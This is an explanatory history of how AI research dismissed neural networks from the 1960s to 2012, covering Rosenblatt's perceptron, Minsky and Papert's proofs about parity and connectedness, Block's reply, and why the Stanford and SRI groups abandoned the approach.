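# The long dismissal of neural networks in artificial intelligence research before deep learning

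## What was dismissed, and by whom

An artificial neural network is a computer program, or occasionally a purpose-built machine, that consists of many simple connected units. Its builders show it examples and adjust the strengths of its connections until it gives the right answers, rather than writing rules for telling one picture from another. According to Oregon State University's *A Brief History of AI*, the mathematics goes back to the 1940s, and Marvin Minsky, who later became the approach's best-known critic, built the first such machine in 1951. From about 1965 until 2012, except for a period of renewed interest after 1986, much of the field of artificial intelligence (AI) treated neural networks as a failure or a second-rate method.

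According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* (summer 2026), neural networks now run the kind of AI that has become ubiquitous, and they are trained on material ranging from scientific papers and ancient scriptures to social media threads and huge libraries of video. They recognise images and speech, and they generate text, computer code and molecules, according to the textbook chapter *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*. So the field now depends on a method it set aside for decades. How that happened bears on the open question of how much weight to give machine-learning researchers' opinions on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction.

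### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, a much simplified nerve cell. It receives numbers along its incoming connections, multiplies each number by the strength of that connection (the weight) and adds up the results. If the sum reaches a threshold, the unit puts out a 1. Otherwise it puts out a 0. With inputs $v_i$, weights $w_i$ and threshold $\theta$, the output $o$ is

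$$o = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i w_i v_i \ge \theta, \qquad o = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. It outputs 1 when only the first input is on, because the sum of 0.6 is above the threshold, and 0 when only the second is on, because the sum is then 0.3.

Now suppose the trainer wants a 1 whenever at least one input is on. The unit already gives the right answer in three of the four possible cases and fails when only the second input is on. Training means changing the weights in response to errors like that one. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, sets out the rule that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised for this:

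$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - o)\,v_i$$

Here $t$ is the desired output, $o$ the actual one, and $\eta$ a step size between 0 and 1, say 0.25. The desired output was 1 and the actual output 0, so $t - o = 1$. The second input was on, so its weight rises by 0.25 to 0.55. The first input was off, so its weight stays where it was. Either input alone now clears the threshold, and with both off the sum is still zero. One correction was enough. (The threshold stayed fixed here for simplicity. In practice trainers usually adjust it too, by treating it as one more weight.)

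Harder tasks take many more corrections, and it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that it does if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example. The rule then reaches such a setting after finitely many corrections, whatever the starting weights. Novikoff gave a short geometric proof in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963). Minsky said years later that he had not believed the claim at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt greatly for guessing it. Some tasks don't meet Rosenblatt's condition because no setting of a single layer's weights works for them, and Minsky and Seymour Papert focused their 1969 proofs on these tasks.

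A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs. In its simplest form, Rosenblatt's trainable network, the perceptron, had only one layer of adjustable weights. A multilayer network has one or more trained layers between input and output. These extra layers let it do more, but when its answer is wrong, the trainer has to work out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error. Backpropagation, which became the standard method, does this by passing the error backwards through the network. It became widely known only in 1986.

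### The perceptron and its publicity

Rosenblatt worked at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, where the US Navy's research office began to support his project in July 1957. A year later he introduced the perceptron in the laboratory's magazine (Rosenblatt, 1958). He wrote that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

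The performance Rosenblatt predicted was more modest than his prose suggested. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each of two groups, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would respond correctly to a shape from its training 92 percent of the time and to a new square or circle 85 percent of the time. With unlimited training, both figures would settle at 88.7 percent. He also granted that the first version he analysed could not form categories without help, because it drifted into giving the same response to everything.

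In July 1958, the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* reported that the pilot perceptron was about a year from completion. Rosenblatt's group had run its experiments as simulations on an ordinary IBM 704 computer. The newsletter nonetheless announced that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a system that perceives without human training.

The newspapers followed that lead. On July 13, 1958, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The Mark I, the room-sized machine now in the Smithsonian's collections, did not yet exist, although Smithsonian magazine treats the headline as a description of it. In another headline, reprinted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, the *Times* promised a computer that would "Read and Grow Wiser". Rosenblatt did little to temper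 expectations, claiming at the time that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their own existence. No machine of the period could do this, so critics needed only to hold him to his claim.

The Mark I itself was a slow, modest machine. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors in place of film. Effectively random wiring connected these 400 sensors to 512 "association units", which fed eight response units. Only the connections into the response units were adjustable. Each weight was the position of an electrical dial, which a small motor turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. To train the machine, an operator showed it a pattern, read the response lights, flipped a switch beside each wrong one, and checked every few seconds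 until the motors had turned far enough to change the answer. Erasing what it had learned took about twenty minutes.

The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory demonstrated the Mark I Perceptron to reporters on June 23, 1960, according to SNAC's archive catalogue entry, *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. Film from the mid-1960s shows an operator teaching a perceptron to distinguish men from women. The perceptron classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair.

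Olazaran points out that 512 motorised weights already filled a room, so a machine with thousands would have been impractically large. Other groups tried to shrink the parts. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford University built a suitcase-sized device called the adaline and found a training rule in 1960, independently of Rosenblatt. A third group, at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, started work after Rosenblatt turned up uninvited to give a talk.

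### The rival programme

These groups shared a research programme called connectionism, which sought to produce intelligence by training networks of simple units. Its rival, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules a programmer supplies. The early showpiece of symbolic AI was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised in the mid-1950s to prove theorems in logic. It searched for proofs through a branching tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to cut off branches that looked unpromising.

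To get a computer to recognise a handwritten 8, a symbolic programmer has to foresee the ways in which people close, or fail to close, its loops, while a connectionist trains a network on a large number of handwritten 8s. Rosenblatt was openly scornful of the symbolic approach. He told *The New Yorker* in 1958 that digital computers were basically adding machines and that specialists had to spoon-feed them their problems.

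The symbolic side had the stronger institutions. According to Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, Newell, Simon, Minsky and John McCarthy founded the three leading American centres of AI research, at what are now Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford. They were also four of the eleven people who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in its first decade. Newell later recalled that the people who worked on continuous systems, his term for the connectionist side, ended up in electrical engineering departments, while "the AI folk" went to computer science.

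That sorting makes it hard to generalize about what "AI researchers" believed. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the field had defined itself to exclude connectionism by the 1980s. Neural networks had also vanished from its textbooks. Many people who still worked on trainable machines called their subject pattern recognition and were not considered AI researchers. A poll of the AI field in 1980 would probably have found near-unanimous opposition to neural networks, partly because people likely to disagree were outside the field.

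### Two dismissals

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Rosenblatt announces the perceptron |
| About 1965–1985 | First dismissal: symbolic AI displaces neural networks |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish on backpropagation in *Nature*, and interest revives |
| About 1998–2012 | Second dismissal: machine-learning researchers prefer other statistical methods |
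| 2012 | A neural network called AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |

The critics changed between the two periods, and so did their complaint. In the first, symbolic AI researchers doubted that training networks of simple units could lead to intelligence at all. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) says that the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists. It also compares citations to the two bodies of work. By that measure connectionism led until the early 1960s, and symbolic AI was far ahead in the 1970s and 1980s. Citations can't show why researchers turned away from connectionist work, and the early figures are probably rough, because the comparison depends on search terms such as "deep learning" and "expert systems", several of which are newer than the period in question.

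The dismissal also showed in smaller ways. Widrow's group had named the adaline for "adaptive linear neuron", but once neurons went out of favour they changed the last word to "element" and kept the acronym. *How AI Works* (No Starch Press) describes its author's introduction to AI in the late 1980s, which was entirely symbolic, with neural networks mentioned as an inferior alternative. This was after the *Nature* paper, so the revival had evidently not reached every classroom.

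The second dismissal came from machine learning researchers, many of them statistical by training or taste, who accepted learning from examples but thought other methods learned better or had cleaner mathematics. Their favourite was often the support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes of example. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published in Understanding AI, describes an AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008. The lecture on neural networks and the textbook left the writer, then a graduate student, with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

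The second group is less likely to have simply inherited the first group's prejudice, because the old bad reputation had largely faded before the new one formed. Computer scientists of the late 1970s saw neural networks as old and discredited, but those of the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. The column's writer was a student at Manchester University in 1994, when the professor in charge of AI listed neural networks as the field's most recent success.

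### Three possible explanations

One explanation for the dismissal is shared evidence: researchers saw the same disappointing results, and each reasonably concluded that neural networks did not work well. Another is herding, in which researchers adopted the view because others held it, without supporting evidence of their own. The third is gatekeeping, in which funders, reviewers and employers controlled which work got done and published, leaving researchers little chance to show that neural networks could work.

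Shared evidence, herding and gatekeeping would leave different traces. If shared evidence led researchers to dismiss neural networks, there should be test results that the doubters had seen or produced themselves. If they were herding, some would have dismissed neural networks confidently without running any tests, and others would have kept dismissing them after the results behind that judgment no longer held. Gatekeeping would have left refused grants, rejected papers and jobs that went to someone else. More than one explanation can be true, so each episode needs checking for signs of all three.

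Olazaran's thesis is among the fullest histories of the first dismissal, but he partly decides in advance how far evidence can explain it. He works from a school of sociology which holds that experiments alone never end a scientific controversy, and that the winners' technical superiority is a result of the settlement, not its cause. On that view, shared evidence could never fully explain any dismissal, even of ideas that really were bad, so the view is little help in telling a fair verdict from an unfair one. His account of what happens after a controversy closes is more useful. Textbooks and careers build on the winning side, and the losers find it steadily harder to make their case sound plausible, even if the case hasn't changed.

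There is testimony both for and against the second dismissal. Hinton, who worked on neural networks during those years and had more reason than most to complain of unfair treatment, conceded that in the 1990s other methods "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems" and were easier for a novice to apply. He said this in an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*. But according to an article in Communications of the ACM, there was also a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, the field's main conference, whose initials stood for Neural Information Processing Systems. If the joke was accurate, some of the results that might have changed people's minds had trouble getting into print.

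## Minsky and Papert's proofs about the perceptron

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) worked out what machines like Rosenblatt's could and could not compute. Their theorems are correct but apply only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Many readers nevertheless took them as evidence against neural networks of every kind. The case against neural networks in general rests on the book's guess about larger networks, which Minsky and Papert labelled as a guess.

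### Exclusive-or

Popular accounts tend to reduce the book to one small task. Lehigh University's *Perceptrons*, an online library exhibit, presents the perceptron's trouble with "exclusive-or" as one of the main flaws the book identified. The task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$ would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible pair of inputs:

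$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0 < \theta \\
(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1 \ge \theta \\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2 \ge \theta \\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1 + w_2 < \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 2\theta$. The first line makes $\theta$ positive, so $2\theta > \theta$ and therefore $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last line. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four lines, so training cannot find one.

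Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In a network that Olazaran describes, both inputs connect to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

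Researchers in the field knew before Minsky and Papert's book that circuits with several layers could realise any logical function. Hawkins had noted this in a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes. Some retellings also misstate which function a one-layer perceptron cannot compute. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reports that it is "x OR y", which a single threshold unit learns easily.

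### The order of a predicate

The machine in the book is more capable than a single unit, and closer to the Mark I. It has a grid of points, the retina, and a figure $X$ is the set of points that are black. A predicate $\psi(X)$ is a yes-or-no property of the figure, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The machine starts from a fixed set of simpler predicates $\varphi$, here called features, which correspond to the Mark I's association units. It then takes a weighted vote:

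$$\psi(X) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\, \varphi(X) > \theta$$

Training changes only the weights $\alpha_\varphi$ and the threshold. Without a limit on the features there would be nothing to prove, since one of them could be $\psi$ itself. The limit Minsky and Papert studied most was on how many points each feature could depend on. The order of a predicate is the smallest $k$ for which a perceptron can compute it using features that each depend on at most $k$ points. The features can otherwise be anything, and there can be any number of them.

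By this definition exclusive-or has order 2. With inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the formula $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 > 0$ computes it, and the product $x_1x_2$ is a feature that depends on two points. This is the same as the earlier hidden-unit network, with the hidden unit treated as one of the fixed features. Contrary to the popular account, then, most of the perceptrons in the book can compute exclusive-or, and only those of order 1 cannot.

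Some properties that look harder also have a low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, so no white point lies on a straight line between two black ones. A perceptron can test for this with features that each check three points, however large the retina is.

Parity is the property of having an odd number of black points. For two points it is the same as exclusive-or, and for $n$ points it has order $n$, the highest possible.

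1. Suppose features that depend on at most $k$ points each can compute parity. Any such feature can be rewritten as a weighted sum of products of at most $k$ inputs, where each input is 1 for black and 0 for white.
2. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are black, so the vote must come out right for every shuffle, and so must the average vote over all shuffles. A product of $j$ inputs averages to the chance that $j$ randomly chosen points are all black. That chance is a polynomial of degree $j$ in the number $m$ of black points. The average vote is therefore a polynomial $p(m)$ of degree at most $k$.
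3. This polynomial has to be at or below the threshold for $m = 0$, above it for $m = 1$, back down for $m = 2$, and so on up to $n$. It crosses the threshold $n$ times, which takes a degree of at least $n$. Hence $k \ge n$.

To compute parity, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on every point of the retina. Each association unit in the Mark I could, according to Olazaran, take input from at most 40 of the 400 light sensors, so no amount of training could have taught the machine parity over the whole grid.

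### Connectedness

In their introduction, Minsky and Papert previewed the property of connectedness, which a figure has when all its black points form a single piece. They began with features that each cover only a small patch of the retina. A figure made of three long parallel bars shows why connectedness is difficult to detect with such features. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go to the same bar, the other outer bar is left unattached, so the figure is connected only when one link goes up and the other goes down.

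With both links up, the figure is disconnected, so the vote must be at or below the threshold. Flipping the left link affects only the features near that end and connects the figure, so the amount $a$ that it adds must lift the vote above the threshold. Flipping only the right link also connects the figure, so the amount $b$ that it adds must do the same. The bars are long enough that no feature covers both ends, so flipping both links adds $a + b$ and lifts the vote higher still. The machine then classifies the figure as connected although the top bar is loose, which is the same contradiction as in the exclusive-or problem.

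Features that take in points from anywhere on the retina, but only $k$ of them each, fail too once the retina is large enough. Fill in every other row, leaving $m$ empty rows between the black ones. The figure is connected exactly when each of those gaps contains at least one black point to act as a bridge. Let each gap have $4m^2$ places, and let $x_i$ be the number of black points in gap $i$. Shuffling within each gap and averaging, as in the parity proof, turns the vote into a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $x_1, \dots, x_m$. Now choose the numbers of bridges by the rule

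$$x_i = \bigl(t - (2i-1)\bigr)^2, \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \dots, 2m.$$

The figure is connected when $t$ is even, because every gap has a bridge, and disconnected when $t$ is odd, because exactly one gap is empty. As $t$ runs from 0 to $2m$, the vote has to cross the threshold $2m$ times, but it is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $2k$, so $k$ must be at least $m$. A larger retina has room for more gaps, so connectedness has no fixed order. According to Minsky and Papert, a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around requires features that each depend on many hundreds of points.

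An ordinary computer program can check whether the black squares are all connected using little memory. It starts at one black square, marks its black neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and checks whether any black square is left unmarked. Minsky and Papert stressed this contrast, which gave symbolic AI researchers a concrete example of a task that was simple for their kind of machine but required very large computing resources on Rosenblatt's.

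### What the learning theorem guarantees

Rosenblatt's guarantee that training ends, which Minsky had at first disbelieved, is known as the perceptron convergence theorem. The standard proof also gives a limit on the number of corrections training can take. We can treat the threshold as one more weight and reverse the sign of every example that should get a 0, so the weights $w$ are right about an example $x$ when $w \cdot x > 0$. Suppose some vector $u$ of length 1 is right about every example with a margin of at least $\gamma$, so that $u \cdot x \ge \gamma > 0$, and no example is longer than $R$.

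Training starts at $w = 0$ and adds $x$ to $w$ whenever the machine gets $x$ wrong. Each correction raises $w \cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ corrections $w \cdot u \ge M\gamma$. Each correction also adds at most $R^2$ to the squared length of $w$, because $w \cdot x$ was zero or negative when the mistake occurred. The length is then at most $R\sqrt{M}$. Since $w \cdot u$ can't exceed the length of $w$,

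$$M\gamma \le R\sqrt{M}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad M \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

Minsky recalled in an interview that Olazaran quotes that he then started to worry about what such a machine could not do. His book with Papert argues that the theorem's promise of eventual success means little, because a machine with finitely many settings could also find the right one by trying them all. Training time matters more, and for some geometric patterns it grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. The bound allows for this, since $R^2/\gamma^2$ is enormous when the margin $\gamma$ is tiny.

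Some predicates also require weights of very different sizes. According to Minsky and Papert, no simple analogue device could store the whole range for more than about 20 points. This was a serious objection to a machine whose weights were the positions of motorised dials, though popular accounts rarely mention it.

Minsky and Papert thought that fast learning needs structure in advance, and that a perceptron with features suited to a low-order task had a good chance of improving with training. They objected to giving a hard task to a machine with randomly wired features and hoping it would learn, not to learning machines in general.

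### From one layer to many

The theorems don't cover networks that learn their own features. Minsky and Papert commented only briefly on these, near the end of the book. They knew that the larger machines were powerful and granted that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units, but they considered this trivial because it doesn't show which tasks such a network does well.

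Minsky and Papert then divided multilayer networks into three kinds. Networks with loops, where signals can return to earlier units, raise all the questions of the general theory of computation. Networks without loops, but with a limit on the order at each layer, can compute only predicates of finite order. Networks with neither loops nor a limit on order bring back what they called "the monster of vacuous generality". They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, to carry over to many layers, but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

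That sentence now has a poor reputation. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was a misjudgement, but Minsky and Papert openly presented it as a judgement and invited others to prove it wrong. Readers who thought they had proved multilayer networks useless had not read the sentence carefully.

A network with one layer of $n$ hidden units can compute parity on $n$ points. Each hidden unit is connected to every point with a weight of 1, and the units have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $n$. When $m$ points are black, exactly the first $m$ hidden units switch on. The weights from these units to the output alternate between +1 and −1, so the sum is 1 when $m$ is odd and 0 when it is even.

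The parity theorem still holds here, since the hidden units depend on all $n$ points. But they are ordinary threshold units with one weight per point. Minsky and Papert called this design the Gamba perceptron and listed it among the families of machine they found interesting. The theorem rules out computing parity with features that each depend on only a few points, but it doesn't show that features depending on many points require a lot of computation.

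A limit on order at each layer also restricts a network less as layers are added. If every unit takes at most 40 inputs, a unit in the second layer of features can depend on up to 1,600 points, four times as many as the Mark I had. Each further layer multiplies that number by up to 40. A network can even compute connectedness on a retina of fixed size by carrying out the marking program, with each layer spreading the marks by one square and using only connections between neighbours. This is hardly practical, since a winding figure on a 100 by 100 grid could take thousands of layers, but it shows that the theorems about one layer don't extend to networks in general.

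None of this shows that a network could learn such weights from examples. This was the real gap in 1969, and neural network researchers knew it. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to efficiently train the connections before the last layer. His group had been working on this problem. Kesten (1963), in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, analysed networks with two layers of association units, but the group found no general training method.

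The pessimism about training had some basis, because several capable groups had tried for years and failed. Minsky and Papert also wrote that hundreds of perceptron experiments had given disappointing results and that the machines got worse very quickly as their tasks got harder, though they gave no figures for this in their introduction. They described most of the existing literature as "without scientific value" but mostly declined to name the works they were criticising, which makes this part of their case hard to check. The failed attempts gave researchers reason to doubt that a training method was close, but much less reason to think that none existed.

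### Block's reply

David Block, a mathematician at Cornell who had worked with Rosenblatt, responded in a 1970 review. According to *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), he praised Minsky and Papert's "mathematical virtuosity" but called their book's title "seriously misleading to the naive reader", because they had used Rosenblatt's word for only a restricted class of his machines. Block compared them to a ritual circumciser who throws away the baby, hands the father the foreskin and predicts that it will never amount to much.

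Block mainly argued that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as a finished design, while Rosenblatt's group saw it as a "temporary handhold". In passages that Olazaran reproduces, he wrote that nobody in the group considered it a reasonable model of the brain and that no existing perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse. The convergence theorem had encouraged the group because it showed that even the simplest adaptive network could improve. They had moved on to machines with several layers, feedback, and connections within a layer.

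Block also questioned the choice of tasks. People can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. They also have trouble judging whether a pattern is connected. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and it was almost impossible to tell by eye which was which. Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, so he had no reason to be embarrassed if his machine failed at tasks that people also fail.

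This is a good answer if the perceptron is a model of the brain, but it's less convincing if the perceptron is a pattern-recognition machine, which has to compete with whatever else an engineer could build. A short program could test connectedness. Bernard Widrow, who had built the adaline, made a different complaint to Olazaran. He thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything. That goes too far, because their definition allowed any features up to a limit on order, and it covered the Mark I as Rosenblatt's group had built it.

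Block was right about the larger machines, but he had little evidence. He conceded that work on perceptrons with two layers of association units had been difficult, and he could say only that their potential was still mostly unexplored. The proofs didn't settle what these machines could do, so in 1970 the choice was between Minsky and Papert's hunch and Block's hope.

### The later defence

Minsky and Papert returned to the subject in the late 1980s, after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had shown that backpropagation could train multilayer networks. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the story as a fairy tale in which neural networks were Snow White and he and Minsky were the huntsman sent to kill her. The huntsman brought back only a pig's heart, meaning that their book had proved much less than people supposed. Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research,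 partly because he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on premature applications.

Papert defended the book by saying that he and Minsky had asked what perceptrons are good for, not whether they are good. By his count, more than half the book consists of findings in the perceptron's favour. For example, a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, although only a very large one can tell whether a figure is connected. He blamed the book's reception on the culture of AI, in which researchers wanted a single mechanism for all of intelligence and so read a list of strengths and weaknesses as a rejection.

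The book mostly supports him, but Minsky's account from before the revival doesn't. In a 1981 interview quoted by Olazaran, Minsky said of the several thousand earlier papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those". He said no other significant paper had appeared for ten years because the book was too good. In his view, he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. He did not suggest that any research problem remained open.

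Minsky and Papert conceded little on the technical question. In 1988, Papert cited an experiment in which a multilayer network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of an example, and asked whether it was more impressive that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly. The new edition of *Perceptrons*, published the same year, raised the same doubt about a network that needed 45,200 presentations to learn parity on four inputs. Minsky told Olazaran that learning "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, and that computers had since become fast enough for a million to be acceptable.

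That is a fair point about the 1960s, but Papert weakened it by writing that the influential new demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant this as a criticism of the revival, since it suggested that nothing important had changed. It also implies that researchers could have tested the 1969 judgement almost as soon as it was published, if anyone had had the method and the will to try.

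Minsky and Papert's strongest remaining argument, which was true in 1988, was that backpropagation had succeeded only on toy problems and nobody had a theory to show that it would succeed on large ones. Backpropagation is a form of hill-climbing. It improves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The 1988 edition went further and conjectured that no hill-climbing procedure would work very well on large networks, except on problems that turned out to be of low order "in some appropriate sense".

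Hill-climbing has since worked on very large networks, so on any ordinary reading the conjecture was wrong. Its exception for problems of low order makes it hard to refute outright, because a defender could say that language and vision must have been of low order. Bottou (2017) is more sympathetic in *Foreword*, written for a reissue of the book. He thinks it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network research was missing, and probably still is, than to ask whether they killed it.

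Minsky never accepted that multilayer networks were free of the limits he and Papert had proved for perceptrons. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, he maintained that a network without loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture, and called the belief that a new training method had overcome this a "false rumor". He was right that no single network of that kind can count objects in pictures of every size. But a network with enough layers can count them in pictures of a fixed size, and his theorems had never ruled that out.

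## How the verdict against neural networks became settled, 1963–1985

Minsky and Papert's book came out late in the decline that people often blame on it. Six years earlier, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important collection of early AI papers. In their introduction, which Olazaran quotes, they explained that the symbolic approach had made tangible progress, while progress on neural networks was "barely discernible". Some people were discouraging such work in private even earlier. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, reproduces Nils Nilsson's memory of applying for a job at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1961. A researcher there warned him that work on neural networks was "premature" and could damage his reputation.

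Nilsson joined the neural network group anyway. But by 1969 both that group and Widrow's at Stanford University had given up on neural networks. Rosenblatt's was the only one of the three main American projects left.

### Why two of the three groups left

Widrow's group and the SRI group had built similar machines. Widrow's Madaline (short for "many adalines") had a layer of trainable units and a second layer, with fixed weights, that took a majority vote of their outputs. SRI's machine, Minos, used the same design on a larger scale. An array of lenses cast 100 copies of a picture through 100 masks, each of which picked out a feature, and photocells turned the results into 100 on-or-off inputs. These inputs fed 66 trainable units through 6,600 weights, which the group stored in magnetic cores instead of motorised dials.

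The US Army paid for Minos from April 1960 to January 1966. In one early test, the group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols, with five versions of each of 15 symbols. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still getting about five wrong on each pass when a projector fault ended the training. Its accuracy was therefore about 93 percent, but on slides it had trained on, which are easier to classify than new ones. Olazaran found the published reports on Minos too incomplete to show how good the machine was.

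Both groups knew that they could get more out of their machines by training the second layer as well. To see why they couldn't do it, consider the rule that Widrow and Hoff had found for the adaline. It is Rosenblatt's rule with the unit's weighted sum $s$ in place of its output:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - s)\,v_i, \qquad s = \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Each change is a small step down the gradient of the squared error $(t-s)^2$. Because the rule uses $s$ before the threshold turns it into a yes or a no, the size of the error reflects how close the answer was. But the rule needs a desired output $t$ for every unit it trains, and the trainer knows $t$ only for the last layer.

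One way around this is to ask how the final error would change if one of the earlier weights moved slightly. With the units of the time, the error would nearly always stay the same. A small change in a weight moves the unit's sum a little, but the unit's output doesn't change unless the sum crosses the threshold. The slope of the error is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, and Widrow later said, in an interview that Liu quotes, that it would not have worked on his machines for this reason.

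In a 1962 paper, Widrow described a makeshift way to train two-layer networks. When the network gave a wrong answer, the procedure changed as few first-layer units as possible, starting with those that could switch most easily. It adjusted the second layer only if no combination of first-layer changes worked. He reported success on a network with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but he had no guarantee that the procedure would work on larger networks, and his group never found a general rule. "We tried to adapt multilayer networks," he told Olazaran, and he gave this failure as the main reason he stopped working on neural networks.

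Widrow also had more promising work to turn to. A single adaline without its threshold made an excellent adaptive filter. His group used it in antennas that learned to become less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same kind of filter to correct distortion in modems and cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Widrow dated his change of direction to 1965 or 1966, when Hoff left for Intel. That can't be quite right, because Intel was founded in 1968. But his group had published its antenna work by 1967, so he was off by a year or two at most and had changed direction before the book appeared.

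The SRI group stopped at about the same time. Nilsson wrote in a 1965 book that no efficient procedure existed for training both layers of such a machine. The book is stronger evidence than the later interviews because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. He also remembered the group's leader, Charles Rosen, filling yellow pads with hand simulations of new training schemes, none of which seemed to work. The Army's money was running out, and Rosen told Olazaran that each small advance was getting harder and no longer seemed worth the effort.

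Symbolic AI also appealed to the group, whose members were impressed by a program Larry Roberts had written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The program turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored shapes. The group decided to build a mobile robot, later called Shakey, and hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Minsky had consulted for SRI a couple of times and knew Minos well. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the group's decision. That's possible, but the interviews show only that the two sides were in contact, and Rosen called the training problem "most critical".

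### Rosenblatt's last years

Rosenblatt kept building perceptrons. From 1961 to 1967 his group worked on his last large machine, Tobermory, which he named after a talking cat in a Saki story. According to Liu, it was a speech-recognition perceptron that filled a room and had four layers and 12,000 magnetic-core weights. By 1967, an ordinary digital computer could simulate a perceptron faster than a purpose-built machine could run one. Rosenblatt's former doctoral student Nagy (2011) recalls in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* that Rosenblatt already relied on large computer simulations as well as hardware and mathematics.

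Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell, remembered a more ambitious plan, in which Tobermory would see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak, and say out loud that it must be a mouse. Rosenblatt was also still interested in multilayer networks. In a progress report, he listed simulations of adaptive four-layer perceptrons among the studies he was writing up, along with work on the chemistry of nerve signals and a theory of biological memory. He was also trying to transfer memories between rats and looking into how to detect planets around other stars, so he gave only part of his attention to the last major American project on perceptrons. He died in a boating accident in Chesapeake Bay in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

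Accounts differ on how much funding Rosenblatt received. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) was his main funder, and perhaps his only one. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that ONR had funds of about 40,000 to 50,000 dollars, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. But O'Brien said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a few years before his death. Rosenblatt may have held several grants at once, or O'Brien may have exaggerated out of kindness to a dead colleague.

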